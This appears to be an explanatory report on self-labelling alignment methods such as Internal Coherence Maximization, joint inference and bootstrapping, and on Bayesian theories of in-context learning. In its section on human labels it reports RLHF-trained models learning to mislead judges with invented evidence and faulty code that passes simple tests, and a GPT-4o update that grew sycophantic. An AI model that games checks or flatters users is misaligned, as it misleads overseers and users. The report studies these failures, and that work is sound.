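# What in-context learning theory predicts about self-labelling alignment objectives

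## Why would a model label its own training data, and what can go wrong?

Self-labelling alignment methods train a language model on labels that the model itself assigned. The designers collect items, such as factual claims or pairs of answers to compare, without recording which are right. The model labels them, and a search procedure looks for a set of labels in which each one is easy to predict from the others. Those labels then replace the human judgements normally used in training. The rationale is that a model trained on a vast amount of text probably has a usable concept of, say, a correct calculation, and that labels which predict one another may follow that concept. Whether they do depends on how language models learn a rule from examples. This ability is called in-context learning, and theories of it are directly relevant to when self-labelling should work.

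### Base models and in-context learning

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a huge collection of documents well. The result is a base model, which is not yet an assistant. It may continue a question with four more questions, because lists of questions are common in documents. Developers make chat products by training the model further on example dialogues, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers. Self-labelling usually starts before this further training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), for example, used base models by default.

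The text that a model takes in is its prompt. Since a base model continues documents, the usual way to set it a task is to write a document in which the task is already under way. Here is a short example, in a format close to the one that Wen and colleagues used:

```
Question: How many legs does a spider have?
Claim: A spider has eight legs.
I think this claim is True

Question: What is the capital of Australia?
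Claim: The capital of Australia is Sydney.
I think this claim is False

Question: Which planet is the largest in the Solar System?
Claim: Saturn is the largest planet in the Solar System.
I think this claim is False

Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
Claim: Mercury is liquid at room temperature.
I think this claim is
```

The three completed items are demonstrations, each an input with its label, and the unfinished item is the query. The prompt ends where the query's label belongs, so the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word serve as its answer, and the gap between them serves as a measure of confidence. The prompt doesn't state that "True" means factually correct, so the model has to infer this from hints in the wording and from the demonstrations.

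*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, used the term in-context learning for doing a task from examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Self-labelling methods typically use in-context learning to choose the labels, then fine-tune the model on the result, which changes its weights. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates two abilities that the term covers: learning a new rule from the examples, and recognising a rule that the model acquired in its original training. Self-labelling relies on recognition, which one family of theories treats as inference about a hidden task.

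A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits the number of demonstrations. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens was enough for roughly 10 to 100. Windows have since grown several hundredfold. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. These sizes overstate how much is usable. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the text gets longer, and long examples fill the window quickly. When Wen and colleagues filled a Llama model's window with pairs of chatbot responses, about 160 examples fitted.

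To measure how accurate a model's labels are, researchers compare them with gold labels, which they treat as correct. Gold labels are more reliable for some tasks than others. For solutions to maths problems, Wen and colleagues checked both the final answer and the intermediate steps, using another model to compare the steps with a reference solution. For judgements of which response was more helpful and harmless, their gold label was the majority vote of four people, which can be wrong if several of them make the same mistake.

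### Why do without human labels?

The standard method of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Some tasks don't need human judges because software can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Most work can't be checked this way, including much that few people can judge.

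Checking mathematics written in ordinary prose takes a lot of expert work. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems and needed about 30 expert referees to grade the 39 solutions. The referees often complained that solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. They did reach verdicts, so this is evidence that checking is laborious more than that it is impossible. But no developer can assemble thirty specialists for every batch of training data, and a hurried reader would miss the kind of fault they reported. Checking can also fail on less specialised material. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts who were looking for mistakes caught only 44% of the errors planted in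 the judge's output, though this is a narrow case.

Random errors in judgements average out as more are collected, but training also rewards a model for exploiting the judges' mistakes, which is a worse problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. Human judges had three minutes to assess an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to assess a computer program. After RLHF, they approved the models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on programming. The model trained on the reading task had become better at selecting or inventing evidence for wrong answers, and the one trained on programming wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tended to run. The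 models were small and the judges were deliberately given little time, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about a careful modern labelling operation.

Later evidence has pointed in the same direction. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more eager to please, to the point of validating doubts and fuelling anger. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new training signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main one.

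*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how raters' preferences can make a model more sycophantic. If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns the same bias, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a user holds a false belief. If, among the answers the model might have given before this training, those that endorse the belief score higher on average than those that correct it, even mild training makes endorsement more common. Under stronger training the highest scores matter most, so a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can be enough to increase endorsement. By the same argument, the harm should not arise if raters reliably reward correction, or if the model almost always gives the same answer to a question, because training then has little variation to act on.

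One response is to train on easy tasks, where people's labels are trustworthy, and hope that what the model learns will carry over to hard ones. Self-labelling drops human labels altogether. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, cites as its motive the fear of training models to tell people what they want to hear. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that are predictable from one another and break no simple rule of logic. This assumes that the base model already has concepts such as truthfulness, which only need to be elicited. People still choose the items and word the task, and someone has to check that the model has interpreted the wording as intended.

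### Labels that fit together under the wrong rule

That last check matters because any rule that a model can recognise and apply will make labels predictable from one another, whether or not it is the rule the designers want. The rule the designers have in mind is the intended task. Any other rule that fits the labels, or scores well on the method's objective, is a spurious task. A labelling that scores well but carries no information, such as "True" for every item, is degenerate.

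In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added a sentence to film reviews giving the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random to be positive or negative. A method meant to find out what the model knows about a review might instead find out what Alice thinks of it. Farquhar and colleagues conjectured that future unsupervised methods, including more sophisticated ones, would still have trouble telling a model's knowledge apart from that of a character it simulates. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to school-level maths problems, and the rest of this report uses their version as its running example.

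Each item has a question, a correct solution, an incorrect solution, and a line with a professor's reported answer. The professor's answer matches one of the two solutions, picked at random for each item. The model has to label the claim that Response 1 is more correct than Response 2. The four invented items below are shown with the labels that three rules would give.

| Item | Professor's answer | Response 1 | Response 2 | Correctness (intended) | Endorsement (spurious) | Always "True" (degenerate) |
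|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50. How many are left? | 22 | 72 − 50 = 22 | 62 − 50 = 12 | True | True | True |
| 2. Adults pay £8 and children half. What do 2 adults and 3 children pay? | £40 | 5 × 8 = £40 | 16 + 12 = £28 | False | True | True |
| 3. Mia cuts 45 m of rope into 5 equal pieces and uses 2. How much is left? | 18 m | 3 × 9 = 27 m | 2 × 9 = 18 m | True | False | True |
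| 4. A shop takes 25% off a £60 coat. What does it cost now? | £45 | 60 − 25 = £35 | 60 − 15 = £45 | False | False | True |

The endorsement column and the "True" column each match the gold labels on two of the four items, which is what random guessing would average. But both columns follow a rule. A reader who knows the endorsement rule can fill in any missing label in that column with certainty, just as someone who can do the sums can fill in the correctness column. The "True" column can be filled in without reading the question.

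A simple consistency check can rule out the degenerate labelling, which marks every item "True". If the designers add a second copy of each item with the two responses swapped, marking both copies "True" would mean that each response is more correct than the other, which is a contradiction. The check doesn't rule out the endorsement rule, because swapping the responses flips that rule's label just as it flips the correct one, so both labellings are consistent.

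A base model that predicts text well should also give the professor's endorsement some weight, because in ordinary documents professors are mostly right about arithmetic and writers who quote them mostly agree with them. The endorsement is uninformative in this dataset only because it was drawn at random.

In practice, the rival rule would seldom be visible in the prompt. Canavan and colleagues worry about features that people cannot detect and that are more salient to the model than truth (it finds and applies them more readily). One candidate is what most people believe. If a model labelled claims by what a typical person would accept, self-labelling would bring back the fault it was meant to avoid. These methods would be most useful where nobody has gold labels, but there the failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

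The intended rule can also be one that the model has no way to guess. Wen and colleagues give the example of someone who simply prefers poems that mention the sun. A model asked to pick the better poem may label consistently by its own notion of quality and never discover that preference.

### Correct labels and chosen labels

Suppose someone who knows the answers labels the demonstrations in the running example. Items 1 and 4 don't show whether the rule is correctness or endorsement, since both rules give them the same label. Item 2 rules out endorsement by the professor, because the correct label is "False" and the endorsement rule requires "True". That label is evidence because it could have contradicted either rule. As correct labels accumulate, they contradict more and more of the rival rules.

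Now suppose that the model chooses the labels. Item 2 no longer tests anything by itself. A model that follows the professor labels it "True", which agrees with every other label in the set because the same rule produced them all. Adding a thousand more items would only produce more labels that agree with the professor. The labels can show which rule the model was inclined to apply, but their agreement cannot establish whether that rule is correct.

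The distinction limits how far existing theory applies. In the Bayesian account that Mao and colleagues describe, one true task generates the demonstrations and the model has to infer which one. This fits labels from a knowledgeable outsider, but when the model writes the labels itself, they may not come from the intended task.

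## How do the main self-labelling objectives work?

A self-labelling objective scores a set of labels using only the model's own probabilities. Nobody can score every possible set, since 2,000 true-or-false items have 2²⁰⁰⁰ labellings, so each method uses a shortcut to find labels that score well. ICM, joint inference and bootstrapping all put labelled items into a prompt and use the model's predictions for other items. Contrast-consistent search, which Canavan and colleagues also tested, works on the model's internal activations instead.

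### The ICM score

The main part of ICM's score is mutual predictability. To compute it, take one item out of the labelled set, put all the other labelled items in the prompt as demonstrations, and read off the probability that the model gives to the label the item currently has. Do the same for every item and add up the logarithms:

```
predictability(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items in D)
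```

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. The highest possible value is zero, which requires the model to predict every label with certainty. In natural logarithms, a label with probability 0.9 contributes −0.11, one with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.6. One label that is very inconsistent with the rest can therefore lower the value about as much as 40 labels with probability 0.9.

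The formula does not measure whether labels are correct. In the running example, the correct labels and the endorsement labels each follow a rule, so each set's score depends on how confidently the model can apply that rule after seeing the demonstrations. The degenerate labelling may score higher than both, because identical labels are very easy to continue.

To discourage such labellings, ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions. The designers supply a function that takes two labelled items and returns 1 if their labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise. Adding this up over all pairs gives the number of inconsistencies, and the full score is:

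```
U(D) = α × predictability(D) − inconsistencies(D)
```

The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 30 or 20 when the search was slow. They based that decision on search speed alone, without checking labels against a validation set.

Under the contradiction rules, two solutions to a maths problem cannot both be true if they give different answers, and a comparison of two chatbot responses cannot be true if its swapped copy is also true, as in the running example. The maths rule still allows every solution to be labelled "False".

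On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions with several candidate answers each, the rules carried more information than this. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, report that ICM's consistency check used the gold labels. Two answers to the same question had to share a label if their gold labels matched, and had to have different labels otherwise. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are among the candidate answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. All four have the same gold label, so the check allows only "all true" or "all false". A model that correctly labels London false, because the British government sits there, then gets Saint Petersburg right as well, even if it couldn't have judged that answer by itself. Shrivastava and colleagues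 kept this scheme so that they could compare results, but they note that it can leak information.

### Scoring four statements about harmlessness

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements. Statement 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and statement 2 is the reverse. Statement 3 is that hacking unit tests (making a program pass its automatic checks by cheating) is more harmless than writing correct code, and statement 4 is the reverse. The four statements can be labelled true or false in 16 ways, but only four if exactly one statement in each pair has to be true.

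Wen and colleagues argue that a model's understanding of harmlessness makes statements 2 and 4 predict each other, and makes labelling both "True" more likely than labelling both "False". The labelling False, True, False, True should therefore score well. They give no probabilities, so the probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic. The table omits the fourth consistent labelling, which is the reverse of the third row.

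| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Rule behind them | Probability of each label, given the other three | Predictability | Inconsistencies | U with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | More harmless | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | More harmful | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | No familiar rule | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | Always "True" | 0.97 | −0.12 | 4 | −10.1 |

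The "more harmful" labelling is as orderly as the "more harmless" one, and a model could learn it from demonstrations. It scores lower here only because the statements contain the word "harmless", whose meaning the model learned from its training text. So the wording of the task affects the score even without human labels.

The prompt also contains each statement's mirror image, so a model that detected the mirroring could predict statement 2's label from statement 1's under any of the consistent labellings by giving the opposite label. The mirrored pairs therefore do little to distinguish these labellings. Any difference between the labellings has to come from the other pair and from the meaning of the word.

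The last row has two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each twice because it runs over the items in both orders, giving a penalty of 4. With these numbers and α = 50, labelling everything "True" still narrowly beats the sensible labelling, because the penalty is equivalent to only 0.08 in log-probability, which a slight rise in each label's probability can offset. With α = 20, the sensible labelling wins, scoring −4.1 against −6.4. Wen and colleagues found in practice that maximising U still left many contradictions, so they added a step to the search that repairs them directly.

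### The ICM search

The search builds up the labelled set as it goes:

1. Pick a few items at random (Wen and colleagues suggest eight), give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an item, which may or may not already have a label. Unlabelled items that share a consistency rule with labelled ones get priority, for example 100 times the usual chance of selection.
3. Put all the other labelled items in the prompt and give the chosen item whichever label the model finds most probable.
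4. Repair any contradiction this causes. For each contradictory pair, try the combinations of labels that the rules allow and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Compare U before and after. Accept the change if U has risen. If U has fallen, accept the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on. Then return to step 2.

The search starts with eight randomly labelled items, which are enough to show the model what an item looks like and which words count as answers. Later steps can overwrite these labels. Wen and colleagues found that with no demonstrations, the model had too little context to work out the task. Starting with every item labelled, whether at random or by the model's unaided predictions, often left the search stuck with a poor set of labels.

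The repair has to come before the comparison in step 5. Suppose item 2 of the running example already has the wrong label, "True", and the search now picks its swapped copy, which the model correctly labels "True". If the search rejected any label that caused a contradiction, the older mistake would block the newer, correct label. Instead, the search tries both ways of resolving the conflict and can change the older label.

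Step 5 borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation technique. A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck at a labelling that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. Annealing therefore also accepts some changes that lower U, more of them early on. ICM accepts such a change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U. The temperature T starts at 10 and falls with the logarithm of the number of steps. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a drop of 5 in U has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step, about 6% at step 100 and 2% at step 1,000.

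A drop of that size is common because predictability is a sum of negative terms, so adding an item normally lowers it. With α = 50, a new label with probability 0.9 lowers U by 5.3, unless the new demonstration makes the other labels easier to predict. This fits Wen and colleagues' observation that a large α tends to give better labels but can make the search reject new labels too often.

When they labelled sets of 128 items, the search took between two and four steps per item on average. Each step computes mutual predictability, which takes one run of the model for every item labelled so far, so the total number of runs grows with the square of the number of items. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate at least n/2 runs per item for a set of n items, which comes to about 33,000 runs for 256 items and more than three million for 2,560. The labelled items also have to fit in the context window,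 though Wen and colleagues avoid this limit in a variant that conditions on labels by fine-tuning.

### Joint inference

Mutual predictability never involves predicting a label without demonstrations. Joint inference does, because it builds up the labels in sequence. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, start from the usual way of getting an answer from a model, which is to take the most probable label for each item separately. They propose choosing all the labels together, so as to maximise p(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N), the probability of the whole set of labels given the whole set of items. For three items, they define it as:

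```
p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(y₁ | x₁)
                            × p(y₂ | x₂, with item 1 and its label shown)
                            × p(y₃ | x₃, with items 1 and 2 and their labels shown)
```

For a set of labels to have a high joint probability, the first label has to be plausible without any demonstrations, the second has to fit the first, and the third has to fit both. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) calls the logarithm of this kind of joint probability "coherence".

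Two practical problems remain. A large dataset won't fit in one prompt, and the result depends on the order of the items, although the right answer to a question doesn't depend on which question came before it. Gadetsky and colleagues deal with both by drawing a small number of items, N, in random order and computing the average log-probability per label. They then average this over many draws:

```
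J = average over random draws of N items of
    (1/N) × Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, the n − 1 labelled items before it)
```

With N = 1, the method reduces to ordinary labelling without demonstrations. With N = 16, which Gadetsky and colleagues used in their main fine-tuning runs, the first prediction has no demonstrations and the last has fifteen. An exact search for the best labels would still take too many model runs to be feasible, so they offer two approximations.

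In unsupervised fine-tuning, a second copy of the model learns to produce the labels. It starts with the same predictions as the original, and training changes only a small set of added weights. At each step, the copy labels a random batch of items one by one, without demonstrations. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, then processes the labelled items in sequence to compute the joint probability of the labels. Reinforcement learning makes the copy more likely to produce labels to which the original assigns high joint probability. After training, the copy can label any item without demonstrations because its weights encode whatever rule the labels came to follow.

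By itself, this training can drift towards giving one answer to everything, for the same reason that ICM can: a model that has seen the same answer many times in a row expects to see it again. Gadetsky and colleagues add a term that rewards variety. Let q(y) be the probability that the copy gives to answer y, averaged over all items. The term is the entropy of this average, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the possible answers:

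```
R = −Σ_y q(y) log q(y)          training maximises J + γR
```

With two possible answers, R is 0 if the copy always gives the same one, 0.33 if it splits them 90 to 10, and 0.69 if it splits them evenly. R is computed from the average prediction across items, so the copy could also reach 0.69 by giving each answer a probability of 0.5 on every item. But labels drawn at random are hard to predict from one another, so J would be low. Together, the two terms favour confident answers that vary from item to item.

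Gadetsky and colleagues set γ to 10, which makes the entropy term very strong. Moving from the same answer for every question to an even split adds 6.9 to the objective, while raising the probability of every label from 50% to 100% adds only 0.69. This in effect builds in the assumption that the possible answers are about equally common. If 90% of the correct labels were "False", a perfectly accurate labelling would score 3.7 lower on this term than one with enough mistakes to even out the split. The accurate labelling would win only if those mistakes lowered the labels' average log-probability by more than 3.7, which is equivalent to the probability of every label falling from nearly 100% to about 2.5%.

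The assumption held in their language experiments because they had balanced the datasets, which requires gold labels. It would often fail elsewhere. Canavan and colleagues give the example of screening code for malicious commands, where most available examples are likely to be harmless. Even when the answers are balanced, the term does not help rule out a spurious rule that is also balanced, such as the professor's endorsements.

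The other approximation, unsupervised in-context learning, relabels the items repeatedly without changing the model's weights. The model first labels every item without demonstrations. In each later round, it labels every item again with a prompt that includes a random selection of other items and their labels from the previous round. Gadetsky and colleagues typically ran five rounds, labelling each item five times per round with different demonstrations and taking the majority vote. They also balanced the labels among the demonstrations, which serves much the same purpose as the entropy term. The procedure resembles Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique that redraws one unknown at a time given all the others.

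This version never computes the joint probability, though Gadetsky and colleagues found that it rose from round to round. The method needs only the model's text output, so it works on commercial models whose weights and probabilities are unavailable. It also works on open-ended questions, while the fine-tuning version needs a fixed list of answers. For maths problems, the demonstrations can include the model's earlier reasoning as well as its answers, and each round then rewrites both.

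### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping is the simplest of these methods. The predictions from one round become the demonstrations for the next, and there is no score to compute and no step that accepts or rejects a label. Repeated in-context relabelling is one form of it. Shrivastava and colleagues used another, in which each round labels a fresh set of items:

1. The model labels a random subset of the items without demonstrations.
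2. Some of those items, with their predicted labels, become demonstrations for labelling a second random subset. Half of them carry the label "True" and half "False".
3. Items from the second subset, with their new labels, become demonstrations for the next round, usually in larger numbers.

In the main experiments, the model first predicted labels without any demonstrations. It then predicted labels again from prompts containing eight demonstrations labelled in the first round. These second-round labels were used for the demonstrations in the final prompts, which contained 128 demonstrations for testing or 32 for producing labels to fine-tune on. Starting from random labels instead of the model's first-round predictions made little difference.

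The even split in step 2 prevents a feedback loop. If most demonstrations say "True", the model becomes more likely to answer "True", so the next round's demonstrations contain even more "True" labels, and the labels can end up degenerate. The split requires no gold labels because it balances the model's own predictions. The split may still mislead the model when the true proportions are very uneven. If very few items are false, most of the demonstrations marked "False" will probably be mistakes.

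Shrivastava and colleagues also tried two refinements. The first used only the most confident predictions as demonstrations, taking the top 64 for each label from a subset of 512 items. This was meant to let the model settle the easy questions first and use them to work out the harder ones, as they suspected ICM was doing. The second applied consistency rules between rounds. For example, when two comparisons mirrored each other, the one that the model scored as more likely to be true became "True" and the other "False".

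Bootstrapping tends to increase mutual predictability, although it doesn't measure it. Each new label is the model's best guess given the labels already in place, so it will usually fit them. Bootstrapping also takes much less compute than ICM's search, since the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of items. Using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 items with ICM on four high-end graphics processors. Bootstrapping with up to 128 demonstrations took about 40 minutes for 1,000 items from the same dataset.

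### Rewards based on a single question

A separate group of methods trains a model on its own answers to one question at a time. With majority-vote rewards, the model answers the same question many times, and training reinforces the answers that match the most common one. With low-entropy rewards, training reinforces text that the model predicts with high confidence. Neither kind of reward depends on labels for other questions, so neither measures whether a set of labels follows a common rule, although training on one question can still affect others through the shared weights. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that such rewards mainly strengthen the model's existing tendencies. They prove that, if the most common answer stays the same throughout training, majority-vote rewards push its probability towards 100%, whether it is right or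 wrong. When they trained a small Qwen model on maths problems, performance rose at first and later fell with each of five such rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetitive ones. Small training sets could avoid the collapse, and He and colleagues consider these rewards useful for adapting a model to a narrow set of problems. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) likewise warns that optimising confidence can break the link between confidence and correctness, and describes a method that adds a reward for novelty to counter the collapse.

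### The methods side by side

The last column lists what the designers supply besides the items and the wording of the task.

| Method | What the model sees when predicting a label | What the method maximises | Other outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | All the other labelled items | α × mutual predictability − inconsistencies | Rules for which labels contradict each other; on TruthfulQA, groups based on gold labels |
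| Joint inference by fine-tuning | For scoring, the labelled items earlier in a random sequence; for the final labels, the item alone | Average log-probability of the labels, plus a reward for a varied mix of answers | A fixed list of answers; the assumption that they are about equally common, which held in the language tests because gold labels had balanced the data |
| Joint inference by relabelling | A random selection of other items with the previous round's labels | No explicit score, though joint probability rose in practice | A balanced mix of labels in the demonstrations; the same balanced language datasets |
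| Bootstrapping | Other items with labels predicted in the previous round | No explicit score | Equal numbers of "True" and "False" demonstrations; sometimes consistency rules |
| Majority-vote reward | The question alone | Agreement with the most common of the model's own answers | A way to extract final answers and compare them |
| Low-entropy reward | The question alone | The model's confidence in the text of its answer | None |

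## How can in-context learning be treated as inference about a hidden task?

The objectives that put labelled items into a prompt all rely on the probability that a model gives to a label after reading other labelled items. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model infers which hidden source probably produced the text so far, then predicts what that source would produce next.

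In an example from Xie and colleagues, the prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would be just as true. They trace this ability to the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, whereas a recipe moves from ingredients to steps. A model that identifies the type of document early will predict the rest better, so training on prediction rewards this inference. The two completed lines indicate a pattern that the model learned from biographies. Xie and colleagues call the hidden source of a document its concept. A latent task is a concept that determines how labels follow from inputs.

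### An average over tasks

If a model predicted its pretraining text perfectly, its probability for a label would be an average over all the latent tasks:

```
p(label | prompt) = Σₜ p(t | prompt) × p(label | t, prompt)

where  p(t | prompt) = p(t) × p(prompt | t) / p(prompt)
```

The first factor in the sum is the weight on task t, called its posterior, and the second is the probability of the label if t is the right task. The second line gives the posterior by Bayes' rule. The task prior p(t) is the weight on the task before the model reads the prompt, which depends on how common text from that task was in pretraining. The likelihood p(prompt | t) is the probability that the task would produce this exact prompt, both inputs and labels. Dividing by p(prompt) makes the posteriors add up to 1.

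The formula describes only the model's outputs, so a network could match these probabilities without storing a list of tasks or computing the sum. In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derived the same average for any network architecture and for a much wider class of documents than Xie and colleagues considered.

### One update by hand

Suppose a model considers only two tasks for the maths items in the running example, correctness and endorsement by the professor. The numbers are invented. The prior is 0.3 for correctness and 0.7 for endorsement. Under the endorsement task, the model gives the matching label a probability of 0.95, because it only has to compare two numbers. Under the correctness task, it gives the right label a probability of 0.90, because it can make arithmetic mistakes. Both tasks use the same questions, so the inputs don't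 favour either.

Someone who knows the answers labels items 1, 4 and 2, in that order. The query is item 3, for which the correct label is "True" and the endorsement label is "False".

| Label just read | Its probability under correctness | Its probability under endorsement | Weight on correctness | Weight on endorsement | Probability of "True" for item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
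| Item 1: True | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Item 4: False | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Item 2: False | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.79 |

The last row comes from multiplying each weight in the row above by the probability of the new label, which gives 0.278 × 0.90 = 0.250 for correctness and 0.722 × 0.05 = 0.036 for endorsement. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.87 and 0.13. The prediction for item 3 is 0.87 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.79.

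The labels on items 1 and 4 fit both tasks, but they shift some weight towards endorsement because that task gives them higher probability. A correct label can therefore count slightly against the correctness task. Item 2 shifts weight back towards correctness because the two tasks favour different labels for it.

### The theorem and its distinguishability condition

Xie and colleagues proved what happens to such updates as the number of examples, n, grows without limit. They assume that each pretraining document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. The concept fixes the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A prompt contains n examples, all generated by the same concept and separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Each example has k tokens, the last of which is the label. They also assume the language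 model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly.

If the prompt's concept is distinguishable from every other concept, the model's most probable label becomes the most probable label under that concept. The model's error rate then falls to the lowest any predictor could achieve, which is above zero if the labels are partly random.

The proof takes the ratio of the whole prompt's probability under a rival concept to its probability under the right one. This ratio equals exp(n × r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added. With r = −0.5, the ratio is 0.0067 after 10 examples and 0.000045 after 20. Once every rival's weight has shrunk this way, only the right concept contributes to the average.

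The difficulty is that prompts don't resemble pretraining text. In a biography, "German" might lead on to an occupation, but hardly ever to "Mahatma Gandhi". Every join between two examples is therefore improbable under all the concepts, and it may happen to be less improbable under a wrong one. Each example brings genuine evidence from its own tokens and possibly misleading evidence from the join. The distinguishability condition requires the genuine evidence to be larger, for every rival:

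```
KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ  >  ε_start + ε_delim
```

KLⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at the j-th token of an example. It measures how much that token favours the right concept over the rival on average, in nats (units of natural logarithm). The terms on the right are upper limits on the misleading evidence from the way examples start and from the delimiters. These limits are conservative. In a process with 100 hidden states, ε_start is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats per example. The condition is sufficient for the theorem, but in-context learning may well succeed without it.

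The sum on the left includes the input tokens, so longer examples make concepts easier to distinguish. This helps a model tell a biography from a recipe, but not correctness from endorsement, because those two tasks share their inputs and only the label can separate them. The joins should be about equally misleading under both tasks and nearly cancel out, but the theorem's worst-case limits don't account for that.

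Distinguishable tasks can still look identical in a particular prompt. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris, which fit both "capital" and "largest city", whereas Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul fit only "largest city". Enough randomly chosen countries will distinguish the two tasks, and the number needed depends on how often a country's capital is not its largest city.

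When the condition fails for some rival, the total divergence over an example is below the error terms, so that rival must be fairly close to the right concept. Xie and colleagues show that the excess error is then limited and falls roughly in proportion to 1/(k − 1) as examples get longer, because a fixed amount of difference is spread over more tokens.

They prove this in two settings, but neither covers a spurious task that differs only in the labels it gives to the same inputs. The first requires a small change in the concept to affect all token positions to a comparable degree. If the change affects only the label, the constant in the bound becomes infinite. The second cuts off test examples at a random length and averages the error over positions, so a model that was always wrong about the final label could still have a low average error. The results are still reassuring about concepts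 that make similar predictions.

### The GINC experiment

Nobody can list the concepts behind web text, so Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small artificial dataset whose concepts are known. It has 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens, generated from five equally likely concepts. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a lookup table maps each pair to a token. The concept determines which property tends to follow which, much as nationality follows name in a biography.

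They trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) and LSTMs, an older kind of network, with five training runs for each setting. The prompts contained 0 to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens, and the network had to name the most probable final token. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens, it was as follows:

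| Network | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token reveals more about the hidden state.

Three experiments with the four-layer transformer support the idea that the network selects among known concepts. When the pretraining documents came from a single concept, adding examples to the prompt didn't help. In-context learning also failed when the documents contained every possible transition between tokens but the transitions were random, and when the prompts came from five concepts absent from pretraining.

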